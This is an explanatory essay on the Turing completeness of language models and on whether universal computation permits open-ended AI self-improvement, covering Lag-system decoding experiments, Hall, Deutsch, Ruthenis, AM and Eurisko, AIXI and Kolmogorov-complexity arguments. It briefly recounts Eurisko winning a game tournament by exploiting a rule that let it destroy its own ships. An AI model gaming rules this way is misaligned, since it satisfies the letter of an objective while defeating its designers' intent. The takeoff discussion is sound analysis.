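*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the performance of its descendants as well as its own, and the Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while running. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the Gödel Agent and the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. All these agents write code in Turing-complete languages, so their rewrites can make them better at a task but can't extend the set of functions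 that code in those languages can compute.

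## Language models as universal computers

A language model predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Since 2019, several papers have proved that language models are Turing-complete in one sense or another. Most concern what a network could compute if someone chose its internal numbers, or weights, by hand. A few concern what an existing model computes when given a suitable prompt. The proofs establish very little about which algorithms a model actually acquires in training.

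### One pass through a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions to each position, and a small network then transforms each list. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

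One pass through a transformer always finishes, because the number of layers is fixed and each layer compares at most n² pairs of positions in a text of n tokens. A single pass therefore can't be universal by itself. It is also shallow, because a computer can process all the positions in a layer at once. In 2022 William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith showed that an idealised transformer amounts to a circuit of constant depth. Such circuits can solve only problems in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. If P and NC differ, no transformer of this kind can predict Rule 110 in a single pass for every number of steps.

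A language model can exceed this bound by writing intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought. It adds each new token to the text and runs again on the longer text, so each pass can use the results of earlier ones. With no limit on the number of passes, a model could simulate a Turing machine by writing out the machine's configuration after every step, like the editing device described earlier.

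### Networks with ideal weights

The first theorems of this kind are older than transformers. In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks, which update an internal state as they read, can be universal if their weights have infinite precision. In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved a similar result for a transformer with separate parts for reading and writing. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), later papers extended the result to decoder-only transformers, the kind that most current language models use.

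These early proofs made unrealistic assumptions. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) explains that the numbers inside the network needed more bits as the input grew, and that every token written so far had to remain available to the network. Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits and can process only a limited stretch of text at once, called the context window.

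Keeping the whole history visible also limits what a model can compute if its text may grow only polynomially with the input. The model then makes polynomially many passes, each taking polynomial time, so it can solve only problems in P. Later constructions let old tokens drop out of view, so the window needs to be only as long as the memory the simulated machine uses, which can be exponentially smaller than its running time.

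Researchers also reduced the precision. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the number of bits in each attention weight grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm as the computation gets larger, and the number in the network's other internal values grows even more slowly. For a computation of 10¹⁸ steps, the double logarithm (base 2) is about 6.

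Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, had already proved that a constant number of weights, each with a constant number of bits, is enough for universal computation if the window can be as long as necessary. With windows of polynomial length, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof treats the window as a queue, with a machine reading symbols from the front and adding new ones at the back. In the simplest case, with one queue of w symbols, the newest token records the machine's state, and attention retrieves the symbol from w − 1 places back. A small network looks up the rule for that state and symbol, and the model writes the new state and symbol as its next token.

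*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) notes that this takes at least on the order of s tokens per step, where s is the number of tape squares the simulated machine uses. Li and Wang later reduced this to s^(1/k), where k is any whole number fixed in advance, by using more queues and attention heads. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps on a thousand squares would take about a billion tokens with the first method and about 32 million with the second if k is 2.

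Zhou and Lu reduce the token count further with a looped transformer, which applies the same layers L times before it writes a token. Each token then covers L steps of the queue machine, and the window also shrinks by a factor of L. With L = 32, the example needs about a million tokens. Their proof assumes that the input is already loaded into the network's stored values in the right arrangement, and it does not count the work of loading it. The length of such a network's visible text is a poor measure of how much it has computed.

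*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that no fixed-precision transformer is Turing-complete. Its argument concerns how a transformer represents positions. A common method turns each position into angles, which eventually repeat at a fixed precision, so the network can no longer distinguish positions that are far apart.

The two theorems seem compatible because they rest on different definitions of the network. In Zhou and Lu's version of the queue construction, the weights stay fixed, but the window length and position code have to be set to suit the amount of memory. If these are fixed too, the network has only finitely many distinguishable situations, so it is a finite automaton. Li and Wang's result is therefore closer to a fixed rule table with instructions for attaching more tape.

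### Decoding as a Lag system

These proofs all rely on weights chosen for the purpose, so none applies directly to an existing model. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, instead used a model as Google had released it and changed only the prompt and how they fed it text.

In ordinary decoding, a model reads the most recent tokens and adds another after them. Once the text is longer than the context window, the model can no longer read the beginning. Schuurmans and colleagues instead start the window at the beginning of the text, add the model's output at the far end, and move the window forward by one symbol, so that it eventually reaches all of the text, including the model's own earlier output.

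A Lag system works in the same way. At each step, it finds the rule for the first few symbols of its string, appends that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. Hao Wang introduced Lag systems in 1963 as a variant of Post's tag systems, which read only one symbol at each step but delete several.

Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a Lag system that reads two symbols at a time can simulate any Turing machine. Its string is a circular copy of the tape, with # marking the end. Each symbol of the string combines a tape symbol with, where needed, the machine's state and a signal about the head's movement. Suppose the (15,2) machine is in state 3 and reads a c. Its rule is to write c, move left and enter state 7:

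| Steps taken | String |
|---|---|
| 0 | c b [3]c c # |
| 3 | c # c b [7←]c |
| 6 | b [7←]c c # c |
| 7 | [7←]c c # c [7]b |
| 8 | c # c [7]b c |
| 10 | c [7]b c c # |

Most steps only move the first symbol to the end. The third step applies the machine's rule and adds an arrow to show that the head still has to move. At the seventh step, the system reads b and [7←]c together, so it can attach the state to b while moving b to the end. The eighth step removes the state from the old square.

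Moving right is much harder. When the system rewrites a symbol, the new symbol can depend on the one to its right but not the one to its left. Information therefore travels only leftwards, and a signal has to go all the way round the circle to reach the square on its right. The construction uses a fast signal and a slow one, which moves one place each time the fast one completes a circuit. When the slow signal reaches the square to the right of the head, the rule for the head's square can detect it and send out a third signal. The third signal goes round the circle and reaches the slow signal's square from the other side while the slow signal is still there, and the state then moves to that square.

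For a string of n symbols, a left move takes 2n steps and an ordinary right move takes n(n − 1)² + 3n, where each step is a separate call to the language model. With 100 symbols, that is 200 calls for a left move and 980,400 for an ordinary right move.

### Why the model must sometimes write two symbols

For the (15,2) machine, the translation produces 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. All but 16 append one symbol. The other 16 apply when the head moves right onto the end marker. They replace the marker with a blank square followed by a new marker, which makes the tape one square longer.

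Without these rules, the system would delete one symbol and append one at every step, so its string could never grow. It would be no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton, which isn't universal because it can use only the space its input occupies.

Schuurmans and colleagues therefore let the model write until it produces a stop token, which they discard. Language models already use stop tokens to end their answers. The model can write one or two symbols before it stops, and the window moves forward by one symbol either way.

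### Tests on existing models

The 2024 test used gemini-1.5-pro-001. Schuurmans and colleagues encoded each of the 262 symbols as two tokens and wrote a prompt containing the complete rule list. At every call, the model received this prompt followed by the next two symbols. They set the model to always choose its most probable token and fixed all sources of randomness, so that the same input would give the same output. After some experimentation, they found a single prompt with which the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

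These 2,027 checks are enough to prove universality because each step depends only on the prompt and two symbols, and the checks cover every pair of symbols that has a rule. If the model passes every check and always gives the same output for the same input, it will carry out every step of every computation correctly.

In an earlier test, *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) kept the tape in an external dictionary, which stored a value under each square's number. The language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, received a prompt for the current state with the scanned symbol filled in. It had to evaluate an if-then statement and print the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A short program then extracted these from the output, updated the dictionary and fetched the next prompt.

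This needed only 29 checks, but it left more to the outside program, which looked up the scanned square, updated the head's position and selected the next instruction. Schuurmans restricted the text processing to operations a finite automaton could do, so that the text processing could not be universal by itself. The 2024 paper still treats the outside program as a weakness of the earlier result, and its own method removes most of that program.

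| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Flan-U-PaLM 540B | gemini-1.5-pro-001 | Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct |
| Where the tape is | external dictionary | the growing text | the growing text |
| Cases checked | 29 | 2,027 | 1,857 |

The most recent test is in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026). Google had withdrawn the Gemini model used in the earlier proof, so outsiders could no longer check the result. The paper repeats the proof with Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download, and a slightly smaller Lag system of 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. An automated search found the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. The result is one more case in favour of the 2024 paper's prediction that almost all released models would pass such a test, though each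 model needs its own check.

### Untrained networks

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. Such a network can't follow a written prompt, so they left its weights unchanged and trained a codebook, which assigns a list of numbers to each Lag symbol and translates the network's output back into a symbol. They tried three kinds of network, including one that changes its own weights as it reads, with 30 random starting points. Once the lists had 64 numbers each, every run produced a codebook that let the network apply all 1,857 rules correctly.

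They conclude that training doesn't give a language model the ability to compute, but makes it easier to program, because people can then direct it in ordinary language.

The experiment shows that the whole system is universal, but we can't credit this to the random network alone. Although the network was untrained, the codebook was trained on the complete rule list. The codebook has 64 adjustable numbers for each of 250 symbols (counting the stop symbol), or 16,000 in total. Listing the output of every rule takes only about 15,000 bits, so the codebook has ample room to store the rules. The codebook doesn't do the computing in advance, because it is the same for every program. The random network contributes a fixed way of combining two inputs.

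### What the proofs leave open

In ordinary use, a language model with a fixed window is a finite automaton, as Schuurmans acknowledges, although an enormous one. With a window of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^19,000 possible windows. The Lag method avoids this limit by keeping the text outside the model and showing the model two symbols at a time. An outside program stores the text and moves the window, and its only decision based on the symbols is to stop when the model signals a halt. A Turing machine's tape is also outside its rule table, so the decoding method is a legitimate way to build a universal computer. However, the result applies to the model together with this method, not to an ordinary conversation.

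The prompt also contains the universal machine's rules, so the model only has to find the right line among about 2,000 and copy its output. This doesn't affect the proof, because the prompt stays the same for every program and input. But it means the test measures accurate lookup rather than skill at devising an algorithm.

A plain table could do this lookup just as well. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that, with their decoding method, a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine, though it predicts each token by looking up the previous three in a table. Nobody would call such a table intelligent. The theorem still holds, but we can infer little about a language model from its universality, since a list of 2,027 lines has the same property as one of the most capable programs of 2024.

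Errors matter more in practice. The proof needs the model to give exactly the same answer every time, in which case there are no errors to accumulate. If a model's answers vary at all, passing 2,027 checks shows only that its error rate is probably below about 1 in 700. One move to the right on a string of 100 symbols takes 980,400 calls, and an even chance of completing it without a mistake requires an error rate below about 1 in 1.4 million. Like the small rule tables, the construction can't detect or repair a wrong symbol.

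### What training finds

Theorems about ideal weights prove only that suitable weights exist. Schuurmans and colleagues criticise most earlier work on the subject for relying on specially constructed weights without asking whether a network could learn them from data. In a 2022 paper, Colin Wei, Yining Chen and Tengyu Ma partly address this question by requiring approximations to Turing machines that a network could learn from a reasonable number of examples. Lewandowski and colleagues write that it is still unknown whether ordinary training and use ever produce universality in recurrent networks.

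Their own tests don't fill this gap, because they check single steps and give the model the algorithm instead of testing whether it has learned one. The 2023 experiment offers some incidental evidence, because the model had to evaluate a condition and not just copy a line. Schuurmans found its behaviour brittle, and some other models failed altogether. Although the model had 540 billion parameters, he could not get reliable answers to statements of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", which the simplest programming languages handle perfectly. He had considered the (6,4) machine, but its four symbols required three conditions for each state, and he could make this work only by adding extra states. He expected better models to have less difficulty.

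Training on explicit steps seems to help. Lewandowski and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kaiying Hou and others, who improved a transformer's performance on inputs unlike those in its training data by teaching it to imitate a Turing machine's execution. Writing out each intermediate state lets training correct every step. Zhou and Lu suspect, but have not tested, that looped transformers would lose this advantage. If only every 32nd state appears as a token, ordinary training doesn't directly correct the 31 in between, and the computation may be hard to learn.

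Lewandowski and colleagues also mention studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models failed at planning, logical and mathematical reasoning, and correcting their own mistakes. They argue that such failures can't reflect a limit on what the models can compute. Because the models are universal, they say, a prompt exists for every computable behaviour, and the experimenters failed to find the right one.

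This is true in principle, but it explains very little. The same argument applies to the 4-gram table, which also has a suitable input for every computable task. The prompts that universality guarantees are also useless in practice. By the bounds given earlier, the (15,2) machine may need about a million steps and a thousand squares to simulate ten steps of another machine, ignoring constant factors. On a string of that length, each right move takes about a billion calls to the language model, for a total of up to about 10¹⁵ calls. At a hundred calls a second, simulating those ten steps could take 300,000 years. A model that solves a hard problem in a few minutes must be using a much more direct method acquired in training, and the universality proofs don't show what such methods are or when they fail.

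## Whether universal computation leads to open-ended self-improvement

Universal computation has a sharp threshold. Once a system can simulate every Turing machine, no change to its rules will let it compute new functions. If learning had a similar threshold, a system just above it might be capable of open-ended self-improvement, meaning it could keep raising its own ability without reaching a fixed ceiling. Several writers have argued that such a threshold exists, but none claims that universal computation alone is enough to cross it, and programs written in universal languages have often stopped improving.

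### A threshold for learning

In 1950 Turing estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to write a program with the mind of an adult. He suggested writing a program with the mind of a child and teaching it instead. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little machinery that something like it would be easy to program. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reviewed half a century of attempts to build a machine that could learn and improve in this way, all of which had stalled. Many researchers had come to call the idea of a machine that improves without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall asked whether every possible machine would stall or only the kinds people had tried. Perhaps there was a level of learning ability, comparable to universality in computation, above which a program could keep improving itself.

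He separated this question from two others. A human-level AI might be able to build another AI as capable as itself but not a better one. It might also run a thousand times faster than a person, and read a book in a second, and still be unable to learn anything that a person couldn't learn with enough time.

Hall argues against such a threshold partly from how animals and people learn. Many species learn, but each has a clear limit, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People also learn in fixed phases and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. Nobody has observed runaway self-improvement in an individual mind.

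Another argument concerns inductive bias, a learner's preference for some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. After 2, 4, 8, a learner that favours doubling predicts 16, while one that favours steadily growing gaps predicts 14. Without some preference, a learner couldn't predict anything. A strong preference speeds up learning on problems it suits but can leave the learner stuck on others, so a fast learner seems unable to be fully general.

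On the other side, Hall pointed to the difference between humans and their relatives. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. Humans and chimpanzees have similar genes but very different histories. Hall thought a difference this large needed a qualitative explanation, such as a general learning ability that only humans have.

Hall found the example of science most convincing. Individual scientists have limited memories, die, and become attached to their theories. The scientific community doesn't share these limits, and he saw no upper bound on what it could eventually learn. This also gave him a partial answer to the argument from bias, since a community contains people with many different preferences, and some may be right for a problem even when one person's are wrong. If we could build a human-level AI, we could build a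 community of them, so Hall concluded that unlimited learning is possible.

That conclusion seems too strong. A few centuries without an obvious ceiling are weak evidence that there is none. Science also gained many more people, better instruments and more money during that time, so its growth did not come only from scientists improving their own methods. The example also moves the threshold from the individual to the group. Hall himself suspected that the average person falls just below it. He expected AI systems to need the ability of research scientists, and a community of their own, before their self-improvement could become unlimited, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than others had feared.

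### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch places the threshold in the individual mind. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, he gives an argument with two parts, one about hardware and one about software. He says human brains are universal computers, so they can run any program that another computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. Technology can remove those limits, because we could use whatever made another mind faster to speed up our own.

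The software half is about whether some ideas could be permanently beyond us. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes Deutsch's answer from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If extra speed and memory could not help us understand some part of the world, he writes, then that part would be inexplicable, and believing in such things amounts to believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people can explain anything that can be explained. He also expects AI to gain this ability in a "jump to universality" from a much less powerful starting point.

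Deutsch thinks our computers already have universal hardware but lack the right program for creating explanations. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. He argues that nobody can produce such a process by defining a test and training a program to pass it, because a thinker has to be free to change its own objectives. In an earlier essay, *Creative blocks*, he similarly argues that we can't specify what distinguishes human brains in the way we specify other attributes of programs.

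The software half is much weaker than the hardware half. One participant in the forum discussion notes that with an endless notebook and enough time, he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, but this would not help him understand the result. Another says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing why he was doing it. So being able to carry out every step of a computation is different from understanding it. Deutsch would agree, but he needs separate evidence that human understanding has no limit. Our failure to find an idea we can't grasp isn't strong evidence, because we might not recognise such an idea if we met it.

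Patel also objects that a cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a counter and jump on the handle. This looks like a guess followed by a test, so perhaps creativity comes in degrees, and humans merely have more of it. Deutsch replies that the cat is following a very sophisticated genetic program, which works in surroundings that no cat has met before. This could be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, since he could attribute almost any clever animal behaviour to such a program.

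Deutsch believes that our ancestors could already think creatively during hundreds of thousands of years in which almost nothing changed. He thinks they used their creativity to learn existing customs, because their cultures rewarded faithful imitation and suppressed new ideas. If he is right, Hall can't safely infer from the Neanderthals' unchanging technology that they lacked a general learning ability. A mind could also be a universal explainer and still make no progress for a very long time, so even Deutsch's kind of universality, which is much more demanding than Turing completeness, would not guarantee open-ended improvement.

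### Is general intelligence all-or-nothing?

Ruthenis (2023) makes the most direct use of the analogy with computation in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a forum essay on why advanced AI may be hard to control. He argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares this to Turing completeness, because a system that falls just short of Turing completeness is qualitatively weaker than one that has it. He notes that a system needs little to be Turing-complete. Human thought, he argues, is Turing-complete in the sense that we can model any mathematical object, and so anything in the world, within the limits of memory and time.

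In the discussion below the essay, he explains that Turing completeness is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. The system also needs a way of planning that can use any new concept as soon as the system has formed it. He asks us to imagine someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules, and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. The person will probably win easily without practice, because they can work out from the rules, for instance, that the centre square is valuable.

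The example shows that a mind can turn a description into a plan, but not that this requires a special kind of intelligence. The game has only 255,168 possible sequences of play, so a simple program given the rules in a suitable format can search them all and play perfectly on its first attempt. People may reason about the game without searching it all, as Ruthenis could answer, but that would be a difference in how efficiently they find a plan, which is a matter of degree.

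Ruthenis's main critic in the discussion, cfoster0, accepts the analogy but draws the opposite conclusion. The threshold for universal computation is so low that computers passed it decades ago, and there is no higher threshold of that kind. Cognition might be similar. Animals, and perhaps the neural networks of the 1990s, might already have the general machinery, and later progress might have come from better content to run on it. A system that crosses a low threshold still needs useful programs, which can be hard to find, just as someone with a universal Turing machine still has to work out what to write on its tape.

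The two also explain human history differently. Ruthenis argues that without general intelligence, we would expect to see animals carrying out successful plans that we could never understand, and a world full of processes beyond our comprehension, but we see neither. His critic replies that the world did start out incomprehensible to humans, and became understandable over many generations as language let people combine and pass on what they had learned. Ruthenis answers that an animal couldn't have language and culture without first having general intelligence.

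Their evidence doesn't settle the matter, because both accounts predict that humans would be far ahead of other animals. According to Ruthenis, a weak general intelligence may also look just like a very good system without general intelligence, so we can't easily check whether the threshold exists by testing the behaviour of existing systems.

A threshold would not necessarily mean a sudden jump. Another critic, in the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, agrees that universality is all-or-nothing but expects the abilities underneath it to grow gradually. People could then watch those abilities approach the threshold. A system that could build on its own new concepts would create a new feedback loop. But AI research already has such loops, because better AI helps researchers build better AI, and it is not obvious that the new one would be much stronger. Ruthenis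 believes it would be, because existing data may contain enough evidence for many undiscovered theories. A system could then make progress as fast as it could think, without waiting for experiments.

### AM and Eurisko

Two programs from the 1970s and 1980s help test whether universality explains improvement. Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) explored mathematics by itself, using a large collection of heuristics, which are rules of thumb, for choosing concepts to investigate and experiments to try, and for judging which results were interesting. It added the concepts it discovered to its stock and then explored them too.

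AM did well at first and then ran out of discoveries. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM failed to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Its original heuristics suited later concepts less well than the ones it had started with. To address this, Lenat built Eurisko to treat heuristics as another subject to explore, so that the program could improve its own methods of discovery.

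Lenat found that generating new heuristics automatically was much harder than he had expected. His earlier program AM represented mathematical concepts as short pieces of Lisp code and made new ones by changing the code slightly. Lisp has close links with mathematics, so a small change to the code for a useful concept often produced another useful concept. For example, a program that multiplies two numbers will square a number if it is given that number twice. But small changes to the code for a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule, and often a harmful one. Lenat therefore had to design a better representation for heuristics before Eurisko could make progress.

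Eurisko had some striking successes, including its second win in a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller in 1982, after it discovered that the rules let it destroy its own ships. But it too eventually stopped making progress. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines very close, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

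AM and Eurisko were both written in Lisp, which is Turing-complete. Lisp was universal both while AM was making discoveries and after it stopped, so universality can't explain why it stopped. Nor can it explain why changing the code worked so well for mathematics and so badly for heuristics, since Lisp could express both. Eurisko might have kept improving with a faster computer, better representations or more knowledge, but then those things, rather than universality, decide whether a system keeps improving.

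The failure of these programs doesn't prove that every self-improving program must stall. Like AM, evolution makes small changes to existing structures and keeps some of the results. Hall argues that if this always led to a dead end, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. Something about the way genes describe organisms must have kept useful changes within reach as organisms became more complex. If we understood how, we might be able to give software the same advantage. This is only an analogy, and evolution had billions of years and an entire planet to work with, but it suggests looking for the explanation in how a system represents possible changes to itself.

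### Ideal intelligence in one formula

If universality isn't enough, one might hope that the missing part is also small. In one sense it is. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict the next symbol in a sequence. It considers every program for a universal machine and gives a program of length *l* bits the weight 2^(−l), so shorter programs count for more. The weight of a string x is

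M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To predict whether 0 or 1 will follow x, we compare M(x0) with M(x1). Suppose a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program have both printed everything observed so far, but disagree about the next bit. The 10-bit program has about a thousand times as much weight (2^10), so its prediction dominates. If that prediction is wrong, the 10-bit program is eliminated and the 20-bit program's predictions dominate instead. For any sequence that some program can generate, the predictions eventually become very accurate.

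Marcus Hutter extended this to an agent called AIXI, which also acts. AIXI treats every program as a possible description of its surroundings and keeps those that agree with its experience so far. For each plan, it works out how much reward each program predicts, multiplies this by the program's weight, and adds the results. Then it takes the first action of the best plan and repeats the process. The definition fits in one equation, and under it AIXI gets the greatest expected reward any agent could.

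No computer can run Solomonoff's method. Some of the programs never produce another symbol, and by the halting problem there is no general way to identify them. Hall mentions a deeper reason, that any method complete enough to find every regularity has to be uncomputable. Suppose a computable method P always guesses the next bit. We can write a program that forever runs P and prints the opposite of its guess, so that P is wrong about every bit. Solomonoff's method would learn to predict this sequence, because a program generates it, so his method can't be the same as any computable one.

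Hall still found the ideal encouraging because he saw no barrier to ever better approximations. Ruthenis's critic is less impressed because, as far as he knows, replacing ordinary planning with fully general planning like AIXI's has not made systems correspondingly better, while other changes have. An approximation has to leave out nearly all the programs, and its quality depends on choosing which ones to keep, but the short equation provides no method for doing so.

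### Searching all programs

Some general methods are both short and computable. Leonid Levin described one in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side, gives a program of *l* bits a share 2^(−l) of the time, and checks every answer that any of them produces. If some program of *l* bits can find a solution in *t* steps, Levin search will find one in about

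2^l × t steps.

The factor 2^l depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem, so in theory the search is as fast as the best program for the job, apart from a constant factor. In practice that constant is enormous. The table shows how long it takes to find a program that needs only a thousand steps, on a computer that runs a billion steps a second.

| Length of the program | Time for Levin search |
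|---|---|
| 20 bits | about a second |
| 40 bits | about 13 days |
| 60 bits | about 37,000 years |
| 80 bits | about 38 billion years |

An 80-bit program is as long as ten characters of ordinary text. Tromp's interpreter is 206 bits long, and there are about 10^62 strings of that length. He found it by using his understanding of the lambda calculus to improve on earlier versions, which is much more efficient than trying every string.

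Yampolskiy points out that nobody knows how short a program could be and still start self-improvement. If the shortest one were tiny, a brute-force search might find it. By these figures, though, it would have to be shorter than almost any useful program that people have written. The search would also need a quick test for success, which Levin search assumes is available. It isn't obvious how to tell in a thousand steps, or a million, whether a program will keep improving for years.

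### The objection from Kolmogorov complexity

Anton, a Twitter user quoted in the forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, argues that self-improvement is impossible even with unlimited time. He defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world. He argues that a program that predicts more of the world must express more of the world's complexity, so it must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that its shortest description is longer. He concludes that no program can write a more intelligent one, because a program can't write another that is more complex than itself.

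The claim about what a program can write is nearly correct. If a program p runs without input and prints a program q, then we can describe q by giving p and adding "run this and take the output". This means that

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is a small constant. As with von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, n generations raise the bound by only about log n bits. Yampolskiy cites a proof of this kind by Matt Mahoney, and takes it to imply that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge.

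Anton wrongly assumes that better predictors have to be more complex. One reply to the post imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is shorter and more accurate. A program can also be complex because it contains megabytes of false information, and deleting that information would make it simpler and better.

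Some replies defend a narrower version. If the first program is already the shortest one that predicts the world as well as it does, any better program must be at least as long, because a shorter one would contradict that assumption. This is true, but people are very unlikely to write the shortest possible program, so theirs would have plenty of room to improve before it reached that limit.

The bound also applies only to a program that receives no information. If p reads data d before it writes q, the bound becomes

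K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + c.

A gigabyte of measurements can give the program up to eight billion new bits. As one commenter notes, an argument that left out such input would also prove that children can't learn and that evolution can't happen. Even a 206-bit universal interpreter can behave like a program of any complexity if it receives that program as data.

Most importantly, Kolmogorov complexity does not measure running time. Deutsch describes chess as a search through a finite tree of possible continuations. A short program could search the whole tree and play perfectly, but it would take far too long to be useful. Nearly all the progress in computer chess has come from finding ways to examine fewer branches. This progress hardly counts by the measure in Anton's argument, because the slow, short program already contained the answers.

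A program that receives no outside information still faces a limit. For any predictor P, a program consisting of P and a few extra instructions generates the sequence that contradicts every guess P makes, so that sequence is hardly more complex than P. A predictor that can eventually learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of about n bits itself. Without outside information, a program can't rewrite itself to extend this guarantee by much. But few practical tasks require a predictor to succeed on every possible sequence, and almost every system that people would want to use receives outside information.

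### What limits improvement in practice

These arguments don't prove that self-improvement must stop at some low level, but they give no reason to expect universality to keep it going. A system on a universal computer can still run short of good changes to try, ways to judge them, information about the world, or computing power.

A self-improving program can quickly run out of useful changes. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is then applied to itself. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then find nothing left to improve after a few more rounds, for a total gain of about a quarter. The program rewrites itself successfully at each step, but the gains run out because it uses the same techniques every time. To continue, it would have to invent new techniques, which AM failed to do.

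It is also hard to judge whether a change is an improvement. A new version might play better chess and worse poker, so the answer depends on how much each game matters. If the aim is general intelligence, the system needs a test that can measure abilities greater than its own. Yampolskiy also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who considered the possibility that the abilities we care about are only weakly connected to the ability to design better AI. A system could then become much better at designing its successors without becoming better at, say, medicine.

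For many subjects, the system also needs experiments. Lenat's report *The Nature of Heuristics* describes this as the tightest constraint on discovery programs at the time. A program could suggest experiments in molecular biology but couldn't carry them out. It could collect its own data only in mathematics, programming, games and the study of its own heuristics, where everything happens inside the computer. Automated laboratories have since loosened this constraint, but cells still take time to grow. Ruthenis may be right that existing data contain many undiscovered theories. But when several theories fit the data equally well, thinking faster won't show which is true.

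AI research is partly an exception, because its experiments consist largely of running programs. It still needs a great deal of computing power, since researchers can't be sure how well a large model will perform until they train it. Agents such as those of the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit their own code in minutes, but the tests used to decide which edits to keep cost money.

A system that always builds a better successor may still have a ceiling. If the first successor gains one unit of ability, the second half a unit, the third a quarter and so on, each generation improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds two units. Chalmers argues that a series of slightly better AIs would lead to superintelligence. He avoids the ceiling by assuming that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI. Whether that assumption holds is an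 empirical question outside computability theory.

A comment on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* uses the same kind of series to show how gradual progress could have an abrupt effect. Suppose an initial improvement *a* leads to a further improvement of *ra*, which leads to another of *r*²*a*, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total is *a*/(1 − *r*).

| Feedback r | Total improvement |
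|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2a |
| 0.7 | 3.3a |
| 0.9 | 10a |
| 0.99 | 100a |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The total rises slowly at first, then very steeply as r approaches 1. A steady increase in r could therefore take a system from modest gains to unlimited ones without any qualitative change in the system. The model is too simple for forecasting because it keeps r fixed. In reality, r would probably fall as the system used up the easier improvements, and might rise again after a new discovery.

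We can't infer r from the share of research that AI systems do. If they did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. If they did nine tenths of it instantly, research would go at most ten times faster, because the remaining tenth would still take time. We couldn't infer r from a tenfold speed-up either, because r depends on how much each advance helps with the next, and later advances may be harder to find.
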